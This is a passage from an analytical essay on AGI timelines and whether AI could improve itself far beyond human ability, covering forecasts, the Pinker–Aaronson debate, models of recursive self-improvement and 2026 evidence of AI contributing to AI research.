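| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
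| Metaculus, weaker system, 2026 | One system passes four tests | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger system, 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | None | 2032 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has all the cognitive capabilities of the brain | None | 2028 or 2029 |

Someone could agree with several rows of this table at once. AI might pass Metaculus's weaker tests in 2028 but take another twenty years to beat the top 10% of lawyers, architects and teachers at everything they do.

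Experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark earlier than the experts think, but a weaker reason to expect AGI earlier than they do. Their definition of AGI concerns whole professions, and the optimists' record on radiologists and drivers shows how long it can take AI to go from passing tests to doing a whole job.

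Hassabis has moved his date more than any of these groups. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he gave two to three years, according to Tom's Guide. The later end of his range moved about six years earlier in ten months. The shift is worth taking seriously because he knows more than almost anyone about what his company's models can do, and he attributes part of the change to progress with agents.

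Hassabis described himself as "updating nearer and nearer", which is odd because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. If he expects next year's evidence to bring the date forward again, he should already have moved it. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so his public dates may not be exactly the dates he expects.

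## Whether AI would improve itself far beyond human ability

Even if Hassabis is right and a machine has all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain by 2029, it could remain about as good as a competent professional for the next fifty years. A singularity would follow only if machine intelligence could be raised far past the human level, and if machines took over the work of raising it and did it faster each time.

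### Better and better gadgets

Pinker doubts that intelligence is a quantity anyone can keep raising. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a written exchange on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. If the goal changes, a smart move can become a stupid one, as when a basketball team wants to lose. He therefore thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He sees no reason to care whether the best self-driving program would also make a good babysitter.

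Aaronson admits he can't define superintelligence, but he offers as an example a program that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

Pinker replies that Einstein was wrong about plenty of things, and a faster Einstein would have made the same mistakes sooner. He has better arguments about how science works. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a faster search hardly helps. If you write each theory as a string of ones and zeros, searching a thousand times faster only lets you cover strings about ten digits longer. Greater intelligence also wouldn't shorten the time it takes to run particle accelerator experiments or clinical trials.

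Aaronson answers that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for guessing which theories to try, in addition to the extra speed. This addresses the search argument but not the time experiments take. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, an infinitely fast thinker would finish in eight years instead of ten. General relativity needed much less laboratory work than a drug does, so experiments limit the speedup more in some fields than in others. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers.

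### What correlated abilities show

People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called g, for general intelligence, and Pinker himself defends its use. Sarah Constantin, another blogger, asked why g shouldn't extend beyond the smartest humans.

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker answers that g describes differences among people, within the narrow human range. He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers tend to be better shooters and fencers, but this correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. He adds that in the 1970s, a few lines of code could beat everyone at recalling strings of digits, a standard part of IQ tests.

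In his reply to Pinker this autumn, Alexander points out that researchers have found something like g in rats, primates and birds. Comparisons between species also rank chimpanzees above mice, perhaps simply because chimpanzees have more neurons. He thinks the intelligence of language models depends on parameters and training data in much the same way.

Models' test scores do rise and fall together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that Alexander cites for his common factor, reports that three components explain about 97% of the variation in scores. The largest is a weighted average of all the tests, and the other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 90% of the variation across 19 models and five tests, and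 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one explains 75% across 156 models and ten tests. Some of the earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives weaker support for a single factor. One common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and in one of their analyses Ilić and Gignac found that a model with two factors fitted the scores acceptably.

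If you know how a model did on four tests, you can make a good guess about the fifth. But scores can rise together without a single general ability behind them. Suppose a model's scores in mathematics and writing each depend on its generation and on a separate talent for that subject, and that the generations differ three times as much as the talents do. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.9, even though talent for mathematics doesn't predict talent for writing among models of the same generation. Something like this probably explains part of the pattern, because Ruan and his colleagues found that their components rise steadily with the logarithm of computation within each family of models.

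*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the high correlations partly to a flaw in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. A set of tests that included clearing a table or learning a job over six months might give different results.

Correlation also can't show how far an ability can rise. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody that Alexander quotes, effectively mocks the idea that a vague word can't have clear cases. But we know that a machine can be as big as a cruise ship because shipyards have built such ships. Nobody in 1700 could have worked out the size of the largest possible ship from the meaning of "large".

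Pinker conceded to Aaronson that people might well recognise a superintelligence if they met one, as they would recognise Superman, but said they almost certainly never will. Aaronson replied that this turns a dispute about whether the idea makes sense into a prediction about what engineers can build. He's right, and the prediction doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. For an intelligence explosion to begin, machines only have to get better at one kind of work, making better AI.

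### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

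Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's word "unquestionably" goes too far, because a machine could be better than every human engineer and still find each improvement harder than the one before. They distinguish automatable AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can make advances at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. Good's argument establishes that AI research would be automatable, but not that acceleration would be self-sustaining.

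DeBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, rejects the idea of a singularity as speculation. He argues that nobody has said exactly what a singularity is or how to tell that one has started, so nobody can show that a prediction of one was wrong. He also says that no computer scientist has equations proving that it will happen. These criticisms are fair to much of the popular talk about AI, but the economists' definition of self-sustaining acceleration is precise enough to test, at least in principle. Their equations show what would have to be true for acceleration to happen, though they don't prove that it will, and some of the values they depend on are still unknown.

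Chollet made a more detailed case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Like Cegłowski, he argued that a mind's abilities depend on the civilisation it can draw on, and added that no single human brain has ever designed anything smarter than itself. But a company that could run a million copies of a good AI researcher would have something closer to a small civilisation than to a single mind.

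Chollet's other argument is harder to answer. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet judges that scientific progress has been roughly linear, because the easy discoveries come first and large groups are hard to coordinate. If AI research has the same problems, adding AI researchers might only keep progress going at its old speed.

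### When each improvement speeds up the next

A single number, r, can describe how hard that problem is. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the quality of the software doubles r times. "Quality" here means efficiency, so software is twice as good if it gets the same result with half the computation.

For a given r, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and a fixed number of human researchers would need twice as long to do it.

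Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Once the software is twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
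|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

Above 1, the loop speeds up. If the formula held forever, the software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which is economists' strict definition of an intelligence explosion. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

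The starting speed matters as well as r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capabilities index. Ten doublings would add about 45 points, or a little over three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. So if r were 1.2 and the first doubling took six months, the loop would improve AI in its first three years about as fast as the industry already does with more chips every year.

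But suppose there were so many AI researchers that the first doubling took two weeks. Ten doublings would then take about three months if r were 1.2, and only two years if r were 0.7. So a loop that was slowing down could still produce three years' worth of progress in two, and people living through it might not care much whether r was above or below the threshold.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For software, they rely on work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which implies that efficiency roughly triples each year. They estimate that the staff of leading AI companies and the chips available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. That makes r equal to ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1, which is the threshold.

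This is less of a coincidence than it looks, since both threes are round numbers. They also list other estimates of software progress, including one by Whitfill and colleagues (2025), one by Ho (2026) and two from the work of Gundlach and colleagues. If research effort tripled each year in every case, they would imply these values of r:

| Estimate of software progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
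|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates differ in what they measure. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pre-training, while Whitfill and colleagues and Ho tried to include every stage of development. Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, gave a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The range runs from a loop that dies out almost immediately to one that would be over in little more than a year.

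The estimates differ so much partly because little public information exists about how much computation companies have used to train models since 2024. Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software isn't improving correspondingly faster, r is lower than these figures suggest.

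### Scarce chips and slow experiments

The simple formula assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. It might not, because an AI researcher with a hundred ideas a day still has to test them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

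If ideas and experiments are equally important, doubling the supply of ideas alone would multiply research output by the square root of two, an increase of about 41%. With the number of experiments fixed, each doubling of software quality would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so the loop would speed up only if r were above 2, rather than above 1. If research instead needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, extra ideas would add nothing once all the chips were in use. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips to try to measure which case is closer to the truth, but got no clear answer.

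Better software can also reduce the computation that the experiments need, provided that researchers can learn what they need from small models. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many of the best methods help mainly in large models is evidence that they can't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million does nothing. An AI that had discovered much better algorithms could not benefit from them until somebody built more chips.

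But perhaps researchers found methods that suit large models because they had larger computers every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on small models.

A company can also get around the shortage by using the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This loop is slower because it depends on factories, power stations and local acceptance of data centres. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of this year.

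Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concentrates on the waiting. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. His version is

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability would raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and review and reaches the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit reaches the next model, and the next gain is 5% harder to find. Then R is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 5, or 1.2, and improvements build on each other. If overloaded human reviewers let only 40% through, R would be 0.8 and the effect of each improvement would fade.

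Even when R is above 1, the benefit arrives only when the next model is ready, so an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.2, a new model every six months would multiply the gain by at most 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2) in a year, and a new model every month would multiply it by at most about nine. A training run that lasts three months therefore limits the speed of an intelligence explosion, and cleverer researchers can't remove that limit unless they find a faster way to train.

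### AI doing AI research in 2026

You can't tell from rising test scores whether a self-improvement loop has begun. As Burtsev points out, more money and more chips can produce fast progress without any self-amplification, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while. Evidence of how much AI now contributes to research is more useful, but most of it comes from AI companies themselves.

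Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The increase is startling if it's even roughly right, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and research would go only 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

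Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This seems to conflict with METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but the estimate's uncertainty range is wide enough that both could be true.

Other self-reported figures are higher. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, the company's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic also says its engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. None of these figures measures research progress, and the programmers in METR's earlier experiment believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

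Anthropic has compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Company tests also show models beating people on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The models still do badly on complicated debugging.

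Evidence from outside the companies is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly when it tried one of the questions. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be especially critical of work on questions they have already answered. Still, these results and the company tests suggest that agents are much better at improving a score than at producing research that an expert would accept.

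Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, put the available figures together. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The Epoch index rises by 6.5 points when computation or software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. If r is 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

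Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made programmers faster. If staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity would have grown about 9% per point. At that rate, if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of software quality would take about 35% longer than the last. To reach the threshold, staff would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

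This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and depends heavily on r. If Ho is right that efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in research, which also needs chips. If the real figure was a doubling, the top of the range in METR's survey, the result is 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The judgement that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore looks right for the period as a whole. It is less certain for the latest models, because each extra point appears to be contributing more.

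Measuring R inside one company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared tools and departing staff. Neither could sustain a loop alone, but by Burtsev's method the pair has an R of 1.1.

### Where a loop would stop

AI that passes the threshold wouldn't necessarily keep improving without limit. Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a model on its chips already works at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. And if AI can reduce the cost of only one of two equally expensive training steps, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve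 the next bottleneck.

Burtsev gives an example in which AGI arrives and superintelligence is much further off. He uses illustrative positions on a scale of research ability: today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current approach at 1. The difficulty term, σ, is 2 ÷ (1 − x) at position x, so it rises from 2 today to 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. If the strength of the feedback, χa, stayed at 5, R would be 2.5 today, 1.25 at AGI and 0.5 at superintelligence. The loop would stop amplifying itself at position 0.6, soon after AGI. Progress would then continue through ordinary research, and a new approach could raise the limit.

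A self-improvement loop could also take AI far beyond people in some fields while it remains behind them in others. Improving AI software mostly requires skills whose results a computer can check, so Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in fields such as programming and mathematics than across the board. The result would resemble Pinker's steadily improving gadgets, except that one of them would be building the others. They add that a narrow system might find an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after release, which would quickly make progress much broader.

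In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this May that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These predictions are about different events, so Clark's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he is much more optimistic than the forecasters. A system that built its successor in the same time and at the same cost as Anthropic's staff would fulfil his prediction without speeding up progress.
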